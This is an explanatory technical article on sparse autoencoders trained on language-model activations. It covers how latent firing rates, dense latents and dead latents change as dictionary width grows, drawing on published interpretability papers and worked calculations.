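# How the firing rates of sparse autoencoder latents change with dictionary width

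## What is a latent's firing rate, and what changes when a dictionary is widened?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that interpretability researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few parts from a fixed set of thousands or millions. The set is the dictionary, and each part is a latent. A latent's firing rate is the share of text on which it is active. Most latents are inactive on most text, and the highest and lowest firing rates within one dictionary can differ by a factor of a million.

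Widening a dictionary means giving it more latents, which shifts the whole distribution of firing rates. This matters in practice because latents use memory and computing time, some never fire, and a concept that rarely appears in text may get its own latent only in a very wide dictionary.

### Activations and latents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it produces a vector of $d$ numbers, called activations, for each token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a single neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, with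 the directions overlapping slightly. This works as long as only a few features are present on any one token. That sparsity also gives a sparse autoencoder (SAE) a chance of separating the features.

A feature is a direction or subspace that the language model itself uses to represent something. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and it may or may not match a feature. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Gemma Scope 2*, but Bricken and colleagues and many others use "feature" for both, so a dictionary they describe as having 4,096 features has 4,096 latents.

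### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write $x$ for an activation vector and $n$ for the number of latents. In the standard design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used as their baseline, an encoder turns $x$ into a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, one per latent:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either at zero or above it. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

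$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The $W$s and $b$s are weights and biases that the SAE learns in training. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is latent $i$'s direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a constant.

Nothing so far forces $z$ to be sparse. One common remedy is an L1 penalty, a charge on the sum of all the activations:

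$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction. Training could reduce this loss by shrinking $z$ and scaling up the decoder columns to compensate, so Bricken and colleagues fix every column at length 1. The penalty still pulls all activations towards zero, including those that should be large.

The other common remedy is TopK. Gao and colleagues compute

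$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$$

which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared reconstruction error alone, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly. McDougall and colleagues use a newer variant, JumpReLU, in which every latent has a learned threshold and outputs zero below it, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

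### Width, L0 and firing rate

The width $n$ of a dictionary is its total number of latents, including those that never fire. The expansion factor is $n/d$. L0 is the average number of latents above zero on a token. Under TopK it equals $k$; under an L1 penalty it results from training, and researchers adjust it through $\lambda$. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) falls in between, because its SAEs were trained with TopK and then given a threshold instead, so the number of latents that fire varies by token but averages $K$.

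To measure firing rates, a researcher runs a sample of $T$ tokens through the language model and the SAE, counts the tokens on which latent $i$ is above zero, and divides:

$$f_i = \frac{\text{number of tokens with } z_i > 0}{T}$$

Bricken and colleagues call a latent's firing rate its feature density, and others call it activation frequency. The example below uses an invented dictionary of 8 latents, run on 20 tokens.

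| Latent | Tokens on which it fires | Firing rate | Log₁₀ of firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.05 | −1.30 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.05 | −1.30 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The latents fire 24 times in total over 20 tokens, so L0 is 1.2. The firing rates also sum to 1.2, because L0 and the sum of the rates both divide the total number of firings by the number of tokens. L0 counts the firings by token, and the sum of the rates counts them by latent.

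Latent 8 is dead, and the other seven are alive. Calling latent 8 dead means little with a sample of only 20 tokens, because a latent that fires on one token in a hundred has about an 82% chance of not firing on any of them.

### Measuring rates in real dictionaries

The same problem returns at scale, because the rarest latents fire less than once in a million tokens, so whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, count a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted that rule. Bricken and colleagues had used a longer window, checking during training for latents that had not fired in 12,500 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 102 million tokens. If a latent fires on average once in 20 million tokens and its firings are independent, it has roughly a 61% chance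 of looking dead under the 10-million rule and less than a 1% chance under the longer one. Real firings are clustered, since a document about a rare subject mentions it repeatedly, and this makes long gaps between firings more likely.

The samples behind published rate distributions also vary in size. Gao and colleagues counted firings across 15 million tokens, and McDougall and colleagues used 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 paper on the most frequent latents, uses 100 million tokens for the SAEs trained for that paper. These differences matter for rare latents, since one with a true rate of one in ten million should fire only once or twice in the smallest sample, far too few times to estimate its rate.

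A latent's measured firing rate depends as much on the choice of text as on the amount. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs, so a latent that fired on exactly those tokens would have a rate of 0.0013. The same latent would fire on nearly every token of an Arabic newspaper.

A firing rate also counts a weak activation the same as a strong one. Bricken and colleagues found that when a latent for Arabic script was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic, against 98% when its activation was above 5. A good part of a latent's rate can thus come from weak activations that have little to do with its apparent meaning. TopK removes many of these, because a weak activation is rarely among the $k$ largest. A difference in rates between a TopK dictionary and an L1 dictionary therefore reflects both which latents each one learned and how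 each one treats weak activations.

The firing rates of an SAE's latents depend on the language model, the text and the penalties used in training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" for latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty aimed at such latents and eliminated them entirely.

### Log scales, power laws and Zipf's law

Researchers plot firing rates on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the rate by ten. For one of their runs, Bricken and colleagues show a histogram with a peak near $10^{-7}$ and another near $10^{-5}$. The peaks are two steps apart on the log axis, but both would fall in the first bar of an ordinary histogram with a hundred equal bars from 0 to 0.5. Separating them is useful because almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, and almost none in the rarer group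 were. Zero has no logarithm, so dead latents drop off the plot, and a histogram without a separate count of them can overstate how much of the dictionary is in use.

A rank-frequency curve presents the same rates in another way. Sort the latents from most to least frequent, number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and plot firing rate against rank with both axes logarithmic. If the points fall on a straight line, the rates follow a power law,

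$$f(r) = C\,r^{-s}$$

where $r$ is the rank, $C$ is the rate of the top latent and $s$ is the steepness of the line. Under a power law, going ten times further down the ranking always divides the rate by the same factor, wherever one starts.

Zipf's law is the case where $s$ is close to 1. It is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who popularised it for word counts. In a long text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the third about a third as often. The invented dictionary above roughly follows the law, with rates of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15 where the exact values would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17. *Latent Terms* (2026) uses the comparison with words in its full title, which describes dense retrievers (models that turn texts into vectors for search) as containing "Zipfian vocabularies".

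An exact Zipf curve cannot describe most real dictionaries from end to end, though, because the rates must sum to L0 and no latent can fire on more than 100% of tokens. With $s = 1$, L0 equals the top latent's rate times the sum $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$, so it can be at most about 12.4 with 131,072 latents and about 18 with 34 million. Gao and colleagues ran many of their comparisons at an L0 of 128. At that L0, the curve has to be flatter than Zipf's law over at least part of its length, most plausibly at the top, where rates are closest to 100%.

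### What widening does to the average

Because the firing rates sum to L0, the average rate is $L_0 / n$. Doubling the width at a fixed L0 halves the average. In the invented example, the average falls from 0.15 to 0.075 when the dictionary grows from 8 latents to 16 and L0 stays at 1.2.

A TopK dictionary has $k$ firings per token at any width, so every firing by an added latent replaces a firing by another. The fixed total does not determine which latents fire less. The common ones might all fire slightly less, a few might be replaced on most of their tokens by more specific latents, or the added latents might hardly fire at all. In an L1 dictionary, by contrast, L0 can change as the width grows, even when researchers hold the penalty coefficient constant, as Bricken and colleagues did in one series of runs.

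Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 at all three of their dictionary widths. The average firing rate is therefore under 300 in a million for their dictionary of 1 million latents and under 9 in a million for their dictionary of 34 million.

### How wide dictionaries have become

| Work | Language model | Widths |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | One-layer transformer | 512 to 131,072 |
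| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 (largest run) | 16 million |
| He and colleagues, October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K and 128K |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B parameters | 16K to 1M |

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a layer of 512 neurons, with expansion factors from 1 to 256. Within eight months there was a dictionary 256 times as wide as their widest. It was trained on a commercial model whose size Anthropic does not disclose, so its expansion factor is unknown.

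A wider dictionary can have fewer live latents than a narrower one. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million dictionary were dead, compared with roughly 2% at 1 million, so some 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, reduced the dead share of their 16-million dictionary to 7%, which left about 15 million alive.

Later public suites have mostly covered more layers and more models. *Llama Scope* has 256 SAEs covering every layer of one model. *Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December, covers five model sizes, with up to about 1 million latents per dictionary. Dictionaries wider than the 34 million latents of 2024 may well exist, particularly inside companies that do not publish them, but those in these suites are far narrower.

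One reason to limit a dictionary's width is the memory it needs. The encoder and the decoder each have $n \times d$ weights, and Bricken and colleagues calculated that a 100-fold expansion of a layer with 10,000 neurons would take about 20 billion parameters. For smaller teams, the practical limit is the memory on the graphics processor (GPU). *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, written by chanind-goodfire for the interpretability company Goodfire, describes fitting 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU by using lower-precision arithmetic. Most users may not need that many. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one part of the suite, recommends 64K or 256K latents in general.

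## How does the distribution of firing rates move as latents are added?

At a fixed L0, the average firing rate is inversely proportional to dictionary width. Most latents shift towards lower rates as width increases, but a small group of very frequent latents stays at roughly the same rates. It is less clear how far the typical latent's rate is below the average, because that depends on the spread of the distribution, which few papers report at more than one width.

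### A fixed budget of firings

The firing rates of all $n$ latents sum to $L_0$, the average number of latents that fire per token, so the average firing rate is $L_0/n$. For a TopK dictionary with $k = 32$, this gives the following average rates.

| Width | Average firing rate | The average latent fires on one token in | Firings in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 64 | 156,000 |
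| 32,768 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,024 | 9,800 |
| 131,072 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,096 | 2,400 |
| 16,777,216 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 524,288 | 19 |

The L0 budget also limits how many latents can fire often. If $m$ latents each fire on more than a share $q$ of tokens, they account for more than $mq$ firings per token on average, so $m$ must be below $L_0/q$. At an L0 of 32, fewer than 320 latents can fire on more than 10% of tokens. That is at most 16% of a dictionary with 2,048 latents and 0.24% of one with 131,072. He et al. aimed to keep such latents below 2% of each dictionary. Their final L0 of 50 allows at most 500 of them, or 1.5% of their narrower width, which guarantees that every SAE in their suite meets the target.

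Dead latents don't contribute to $L_0$, so the average firing rate among live latents is $L_0$ divided by the number of live latents. In Anthropic's 34-million-latent dictionary, about 65% of latents were dead, so the live ones fired on average at nearly three times $L_0/n$.

### Why the typical latent fires less often than the average

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that firing rates across a dictionary's latents are approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a Gaussian distribution. A log-normal histogram is a symmetric bell on a logarithmic axis, so its peak (the mode) is also the median. On an ordinary axis it has a long tail to the right, and the few latents in that tail raise the average above the median.

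If the natural logarithm of the rate has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{median} = \text{mean} \times e^{-\sigma^2/2}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation is a factor of ten, so $\sigma = \ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The median firing rate is then about 14 times lower than the mean. At $k = 32$ and 131,072 latents, the mean is one token in 4,096 and the median is about one in 58,000. About one latent in eight fires more often than the mean. The most frequent 1% of latents account for roughly half of all firings, and the least frequent half account for about 1%.

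The factor of 14 depends strongly on the assumed spread. The median is only about 2 times lower than the mean if the spread is half a decade, and nearly 400 times lower if it is a decade and a half. The budget fixes the mean but not the spread, so the median has to be measured.

Gao and colleagues found that the modes of both firing rate and importance fall as the width grows at a fixed $k$, as they expected. They define a latent's importance as its average squared activation, which approximates how much the reconstruction error would rise without it. The logarithm of importance looked closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They saw only one peak in the firing rates, whereas Bricken and colleagues had found a second, ultralow-density cluster in 2023. This suggests that the cluster came from how the earlier SAEs were trained.

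Firing rates in a real dictionary have an approximate minimum, unlike those in a log-normal distribution. Gao and colleagues give extra updates to latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, to try to bring them back into use. They therefore describe $10^{-7}$ as "in some sense the minimum density", though rates can fall somewhat below it.

A log-normal distribution with a spread of one decade gives too many dead latents at very large widths. At $k = 32$ and 16.8 million latents, the median firing rate would be $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, and about 45% of latents would fire less than once in 10 million tokens and so count as dead. Gao and colleagues reported only 7% dead latents in their 16-million dictionary. At $k = 32$, matching that figure would require a spread of about 0.6 decades, which puts the median about 2.5 times below the mean. A larger $k$ would raise all the rates, so a wider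 spread would fit too.

### Does the whole curve fall, or does it only grow a longer tail?

The average firing rate can fall either because the common latents fire less or because the added latents are rare ones at the end of the ranking. If firing rates follow a power law, the slope of the rank-frequency curve distinguishes the two cases.

Take $f(r) = C\,r^{-s}$ for ranks 1 to $n$. The rates must sum to $L_0$. When $s$ is below 1, the sum of $r^{-s}$ grows roughly as $n^{1-s}/(1-s)$, which gives

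$$C \approx \frac{(1-s)\,L_0}{n^{1-s}}, \qquad f(n) \approx \frac{(1-s)\,L_0}{n}$$

$C$ shrinks as $n$ grows, so the rate at every rank falls. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the rate at a given rank by $2^{-(1-s)}$, which is about 0.81 for $s = 0.7$. The rate of the rarest latent halves, as does the average rate.

When $s$ is above 1, the sum of $r^{-s}$ approaches a fixed limit as terms are added. With $s = 1.2$, going from 16,384 to 32,768 latents lowers $C$ by only about 2%. The most frequent latents therefore fire at nearly the same rates as before, and the added latents form a longer tail that accounts for little of L0. A curve this steep cannot start at rank 1 in a typical dictionary, though, because the limit on L0 that rules out an exact Zipf curve is even lower here, about 5 for $s = 1.2$.

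Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured the slope in SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 suite for its Gemma 2 models. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000, both shallower than −1. If each slope held along the whole curve, doubling the dictionary width would lower the firing rate at any given rank by 16% with the −0.74 slope and by 26% with the −0.57 slope.

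The choice of ranks can explain most of the difference between the two slopes, so the difference need not mean that wider dictionaries have flatter curves. Ranks 100 to 10,000 extend 61% of the way through the narrower dictionary but only 31% of the way through the wider one. If the curve steepens towards its end, as a log-normal curve does, the same ranks reach further into the steep part of the narrower dictionary's curve.

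We can check the size of this effect with a log-normal curve. The curve needs a spread of 0.53 decades to give a slope of −0.74 between those ranks at 16,384 latents. Doubling the width while keeping that spread gives a slope of −0.59 between the same ranks, close to the measured −0.57. The two slopes are thus what one would expect if the distribution kept its shape and moved to lower rates. This assumes that the two SAEs are otherwise comparable, which is uncertain because the suite includes several levels of sparsity at each width. It would be fairer to compare the same fraction of each ranking, for example by using ranks 200 to 20,000 in the wider dictionary.

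The two kinds of curve imply different changes at particular ranks. The table shows the effect of doubling the width from 16,384 to 32,768 at an L0 of 50.

| Position in the ranking | Power law, slope −0.7 | Log-normal, spread 0.53 decades |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 100 | 3.4% → 2.7% | 3.1% → 2.1% |
| Rank 10,000 | 0.14% → 0.11% | 0.10% → 0.13% |
| Median latent | 0.16% → 0.077% | 0.14% → 0.072% |
| 99% of the way down | 0.097% → 0.048% | 0.0085% → 0.0042% |

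The power-law and log-normal curves have nearly the same median firing rate, but the rates of their rarest latents differ by more than a factor of ten. Under the power law, the rarest latent still fires about a third as often as the average. Under the log-normal, the firing rate at a fixed rank also rises with dictionary width. For example, rank 10,000 is in the rarer half of the narrow dictionary but in the most frequent third of the wide one, so the latent at that rank fires more often in the wide dictionary.

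### Which curve fits better

Measurements suggest that the rarest latents fire less often than a power law predicts. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted power laws to the firing rates of three TopK dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. The exponents ranged from −1.00 to −1.20, and the slopes were slightly shallower for the wider dictionaries. The power law held approximately in the middle of the curve, but the firing rates of the least-used latents dropped sharply below it.

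These exponents may be consistent with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. A straight line fitted to every rank of a log-normal curve gives most weight to the rare end, where most latents are. For a spread of 0.53 decades, such a line has a slope of about −1.1, in the middle of the range that Peter and Søgaard report. The line would also fit well, because the points are sorted and can only go down. It accounts for about 82% of the variance, compared with 87 to 89% for their fits, so a high percentage is weak evidence for a power law.

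Peter and Søgaard raised $k$ in proportion to the width, using 64, 128 and 256, so the average latent fired on one token in 256 in all three dictionaries. Their results therefore show how the shape of the distribution changes with width only when the average rate is fixed. The two researchers also measured rates on only 100,000 tokens, too few to distinguish a latent that fires once in 200,000 tokens from one that fires once in a million.

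The rare end of the distribution may be heavier than a log-normal curve with a spread of half a decade predicts. He and colleagues considered it satisfactory if about 10% of latents did not fire in 100,000 tokens, and accepted more in larger dictionaries. With 32,768 latents, an L0 of 50 and a spread of 0.53 decades, the curve predicts that far fewer than 1% would not fire in that many tokens. Clustering explains some of the gap, since 100,000 tokens is only about a hundred documents of the length they trained on, and a latent for a rare subject may not fire in any of them. The rest would have to come from dead latents or from a real excess of very rare ones. The log-normal curve therefore describes the middle and upper part of the distribution reasonably well, but probably underestimates the share of latents that rarely or never fire.

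A power law may still describe how often the language model's own features occur. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, uses a Zipfian distribution of feature frequencies by default, on the grounds that concepts in natural data follow power laws. Even so, the latents' firing rates need not follow the same curve. Michaud and colleagues wanted to estimate feature frequencies from the slopes of the latents' firing-rate curves, because those frequencies affect how a dictionary divides its latents among features, but they list several reasons for caution. A general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one takes over (feature absorption), a latent can stand for a combination of features, and many latents can share one feature manifold. Each of these changes the latents' firing rates even if the features occur just as often.

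### Measured shifts from one width to the next

*Gemma Scope* (2024) has the clearest series of widths for a large language model, with dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and so on up to 524,288 latents. All were trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B with the same sparsity coefficient and have an L0 of about 50. In histograms of firing rates over about 20 million tokens, the mode and most of the mass move lower as the width increases, but a cluster of very frequent latents remains at every width. If L0 were exactly 50 throughout, the average latent would fire on one token in 328 at the narrowest width and one in 10,486 at the widest. Even at the widest, it would fire nearly 2,000 times in the sample, so the shift of the main peak is well measured.

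He and colleagues found the same leftward shift in SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B when the dictionary grew from about 32,000 to 128,000 latents. They attribute it to the fixed budget, since $k$ is 50 at both widths. Both papers present the shift as histograms, so its direction is clearer than its size.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best source of figures at several widths with $k$ held constant, though it studies a different kind of data. It trains TopK SAEs on text embeddings, in which a single vector represents a whole text. The texts are the abstracts of 153,000 machine-learning papers and 272,000 astrophysics papers, with separate SAEs for each subject. A latent's firing rate here is the share of abstracts on which it fires.

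They compare three SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, and note that the largest has a higher mean log firing rate than the smaller two. This is consistent with the budget because $k$ also rose, from 16 to 32 to 64. Under the budget, a latent fires on average on one abstract in 192 in each of the two smaller SAEs and on one in 144 in the largest.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained SAEs with every combination of four values of $k$ and five widths. For the machine-learning abstracts, the mean log firing rate falls with each increase in width for every value of $k$. The table below converts the mean log rates at three of the widths back to ordinary rates. These are geometric means, which equal the medians if the rates are log-normally distributed.

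| $k$ | 3,072 latents | 6,144 latents | 12,288 latents | Average fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | one abstract in 539 | one in 1,698 | one in 4,414 | 2.9-fold |
| 32 | one in 200 | one in 466 | one in 1,142 | 2.4-fold |
| 64 | one in 77 | one in 153 | one in 305 | 2.0-fold |
| 128 | one in 34 | one in 64 | one in 122 | 1.9-fold |

The ordinary average firing rate halves with each doubling of dictionary width in every row, so any other factor in the last column means that the shape of the distribution changed. At $k = 64$ the typical latent's rate falls at the same pace as the average, and the distribution shifts down without changing its spread. At $k = 16$ the typical latent's rate falls nearly threefold per doubling because the distribution also spreads out. A log-normal distribution with these averages would have a spread of about 0.6 decades at 3,072 latents and 0.8 at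 12,288. At $k = 128$ the spread narrows slightly, from about 0.36 to 0.30 decades.

The spread of 0.53 decades that fits the Gemma Scope slopes falls within the range of these spreads. Across all this evidence, the mean is about 1.3 to 6 times the median, whereas a spread of a full decade would make it 14 times the median. The evidence covers dictionaries of up to about 65,000 latents, and because the spread widens at $k = 16$, these ratios may not hold for millions of latents at a small $k$.

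The astrophysics results look erratic across the full range of widths. At $k = 16$, the mean log rate falls from −2.72 to −4.80 at 4,608 latents, rises to −3.20 at 6,144, and falls to −6.27 at 12,288. The last value is too low to be an average over latents that fire, because the lowest nonzero rate in a collection of 272,000 abstracts is one in 272,000, which has a logarithm of −5.43. The most likely explanation is that the average includes latents that never fired, with a tiny number substituted for their zero rates, although O'Neill and colleagues report no dead latents at the end of training. At 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, the astrophysics figures fall steadily with width for every $k$, as the machine-learning ones do.

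### The head that stays in place

The densest latents, those that fire most often, do not shift with the rest of the distribution as latents are added. Gao and colleagues examined them by hand in various SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, including SAEs of different widths, and found the same few each time.

| Recurring latent in GPT-2 small | Share of tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|
| Grows more active later in the context | about 40% |
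| Grows more active earlier in the context, except at the first token | about 35% |
| Responds most strongly to the first token | about 30% |
| Responds most strongly to repetitive text, such as lists of dates | about 20% |

Together these four latents fire about 1.25 times per token, or 4% of all activations at $k = 32$. That share does not depend on the width, so they have almost no effect on how the average firing rate changes. But as the dictionary grows, they fire more often relative to the average latent. A latent active on 40% of tokens fires 26 times as often as the average latent in a dictionary of 2,048, and about 1,600 times as often in one of 131,072.

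Some of the firing in very active latents may be noise. The contexts were 64 tokens long, so the first token makes up under 2% of the text, and a first-token latent that fires on 30% of tokens must fire mostly on other tokens. Gao and colleagues describe these other activations as much weaker and uninterpretable, and conjecture that they are interference from the first-token direction.

A 2025 experiment gives a reason why dense latents persist as the dictionary widens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the dense latents came back. They got the same result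 with 16,384 and with 32,768 latents. If dense latents were accidents of training, they should have reappeared even after their subspace was removed.

Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had noticed such pairs and suspected a failure of optimisation. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues propose instead that each pair represents both directions along one line in the model's activation space, which takes two latents because a latent's activation cannot be negative. One such pair reconstructs most of the direction in which the activations vary most, and it persists when the SAE's width or L0 changes. However, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

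An SAE can lack dense latents even when the model has dense features. The Gemma Scope team notes that earlier work found the cluster of very frequent latents in TopK SAEs but not in Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to fire from the strength of the activation. The penalty that McDougall and colleagues added in *Gemma Scope 2* also removed these latents. A comparison between widths should therefore use one architecture and one set of penalties, or the cluster may appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to width.

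Dense latents can also spread through much of a dictionary when $k$ is large. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions per layer, and Gao and colleagues found many dense latents in its SAEs when $k$ was 512. They suggest that as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct activations well by learning something like the main directions of variation and using them all the time. With 2,048 latents and a $k$ of 512, the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. Adding latents also improved reconstruction much less at that $k$ than at smaller values. So the downward shift with width is a finding about SAEs whose $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions.

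Individual latents that fire rarely are much less reproducible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares 96 TopK SAEs that differ only in their random starting point, all trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64. On average, a latent from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, and the latents that failed to recur fired less often. When dictionaries of different widths have different rare latents, some of the difference would therefore have appeared even at the same width. Comparing the overall distributions is safer than comparing particular rare latents.

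### When L0 changes with the width

All of this assumes that L0 stays constant as latents are added. Under an L1 penalty, L0 may change with width, and the average firing rate is then $L_0(n)/n$, where $L_0(n)$ is the SAE's L0 at width $n$.

L0 could rise or fall as the dictionary widens. The sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, so an SAE can reduce it by replacing two general latents with a specific one that points along their sum. If two latents at right angles are each active at strength 1, the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent in the combined direction gives the same reconstruction at strength 1.41, with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, and lowers L0 by one on that token. But a wider dictionary may also have a latent for something the narrower one left out of its reconstruction, and then an extra latent fires. Which effect is larger depends on the model, the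 data and $\lambda$.

If the width grows from 512 to 131,072 latents, the range Bricken and colleagues covered with their L1-trained SAEs, the average firing rate falls 256-fold at constant L0. It would fall 512-fold if L0 fell by half, and only 171-fold if L0 rose by half. The histograms alone would not be enough to tell how much of the shift came from the added latents and how much from the change in L0.

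Multiplying every firing rate by $n/L_0$, where $n$ is the number of latents and $L_0$ is the average number active per token, gives the average latent a value of 1 at every width. Any remaining difference between two histograms is then a difference in shape. In the embedding SAEs with $k = 64$, the geometric mean of the scaled rates is about 0.62 at 3,072 latents and 0.63 at 12,288. With $k = 16$, it drops from 0.36 to 0.17. The same correction would help with Gemma Scope, whose SAEs share a penalty coefficient and have L0s that are only approximately equal to 50. It requires the exact L0 of each dictionary, measured on the same tokens as its firing rates.

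## Why do wider dictionaries have more dead latents?

The share of dead latents tends to rise with width, so the number of working latents grows more slowly than the dictionary. Most of the evidence suggests that training is the cause. At the same width, the share of dead latents can be 90% or almost zero, depending on the training method.

### How many latents are alive at each width

Templeton and colleagues reported these dead shares in 2024 for their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, using the 10-million-token rule.

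| Width | Dead | Alive | Living latents gained per 100 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | – |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 54 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 31 |

The widest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the narrowest but had only about 11 times as many living latents. At both steps, the number of living latents rose roughly as the width to the power 0.7, so doubling the width would give about 1.6 times as many. However, three rounded percentages are too few to establish a law, and the runs probably differed in training length.

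Gao and colleagues saw a higher share of dead latents in a narrower dictionary, but only the wider one was trained with countermeasures. Without them, up to 90% of latents died in 2-million-latent SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, which had about 2,700 latents for each of the model's 768 dimensions. With countermeasures, only 7% died in their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4.

A dead latent takes up as much memory as a live one and almost as much computing time, because the encoder still has to compute its value on every token. In Anthropic's widest dictionary, about 22 million latents were dead.

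### How a latent dies

Training adjusts a latent only on tokens where the latent fires. Take an SAE with an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, and let $d_i$ be latent $i$'s decoder column, with length 1. On a token where the latent fires, the slope of the loss with respect to its activation is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = \lambda - 2\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The vector $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. If its component along $d_i$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, training raises the latent's activation. Otherwise training lowers it.

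A latent that starts in a random direction usually fails this test, because a random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions lines up poorly with almost any error. Each time it fires, training reduces its encoder weights and bias a little, so it fires on fewer tokens and may eventually fire on none. Its encoder weights and bias then have zero gradient, because ReLU is flat below zero. Its decoder column also has zero gradient, because the SAE multiplies that column by zero, so the latent stops changing.

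A latent in a TopK dictionary can die even without a sparsity penalty. If its value is positive on many tokens but never among the $k$ largest, its output is always zero and it gets no gradient.

In the February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal research notes, Templeton, Batson and Henighan described signs of this process in the cluster of very rare, uninterpretable latents that Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2023. These latents put almost all of their encoder weight on the few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Most living latents give those neurons similar weight but also give high weight to others. The three researchers hypothesize that the latents in the cluster never learned a useful direction, so training pushed their other weights towards zero.

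Dead latents can revive when other parts of the SAE change. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, tracked dead latents through training on artificial data. Latents that had been positive but too small to make the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps, as the activations of living latents fell and freed places. Latents that were negative on every token revived much more slowly, and only when the bias that the SAE subtracts from every input shifted. When the researchers froze that bias, these latents stayed dead.

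### Why death becomes more common with width

When L0 is fixed, a wider dictionary spreads the same number of firings over more latents, so the average latent has fewer tokens to learn from. At $k = 32$, the average latent in a dictionary of 2,048 fires about 2,000 times in a batch of 131,072 tokens, the size Gao and colleagues mostly used, but only twice in a dictionary of 2 million. A latent with an unhelpful starting direction therefore gets few chances to improve.

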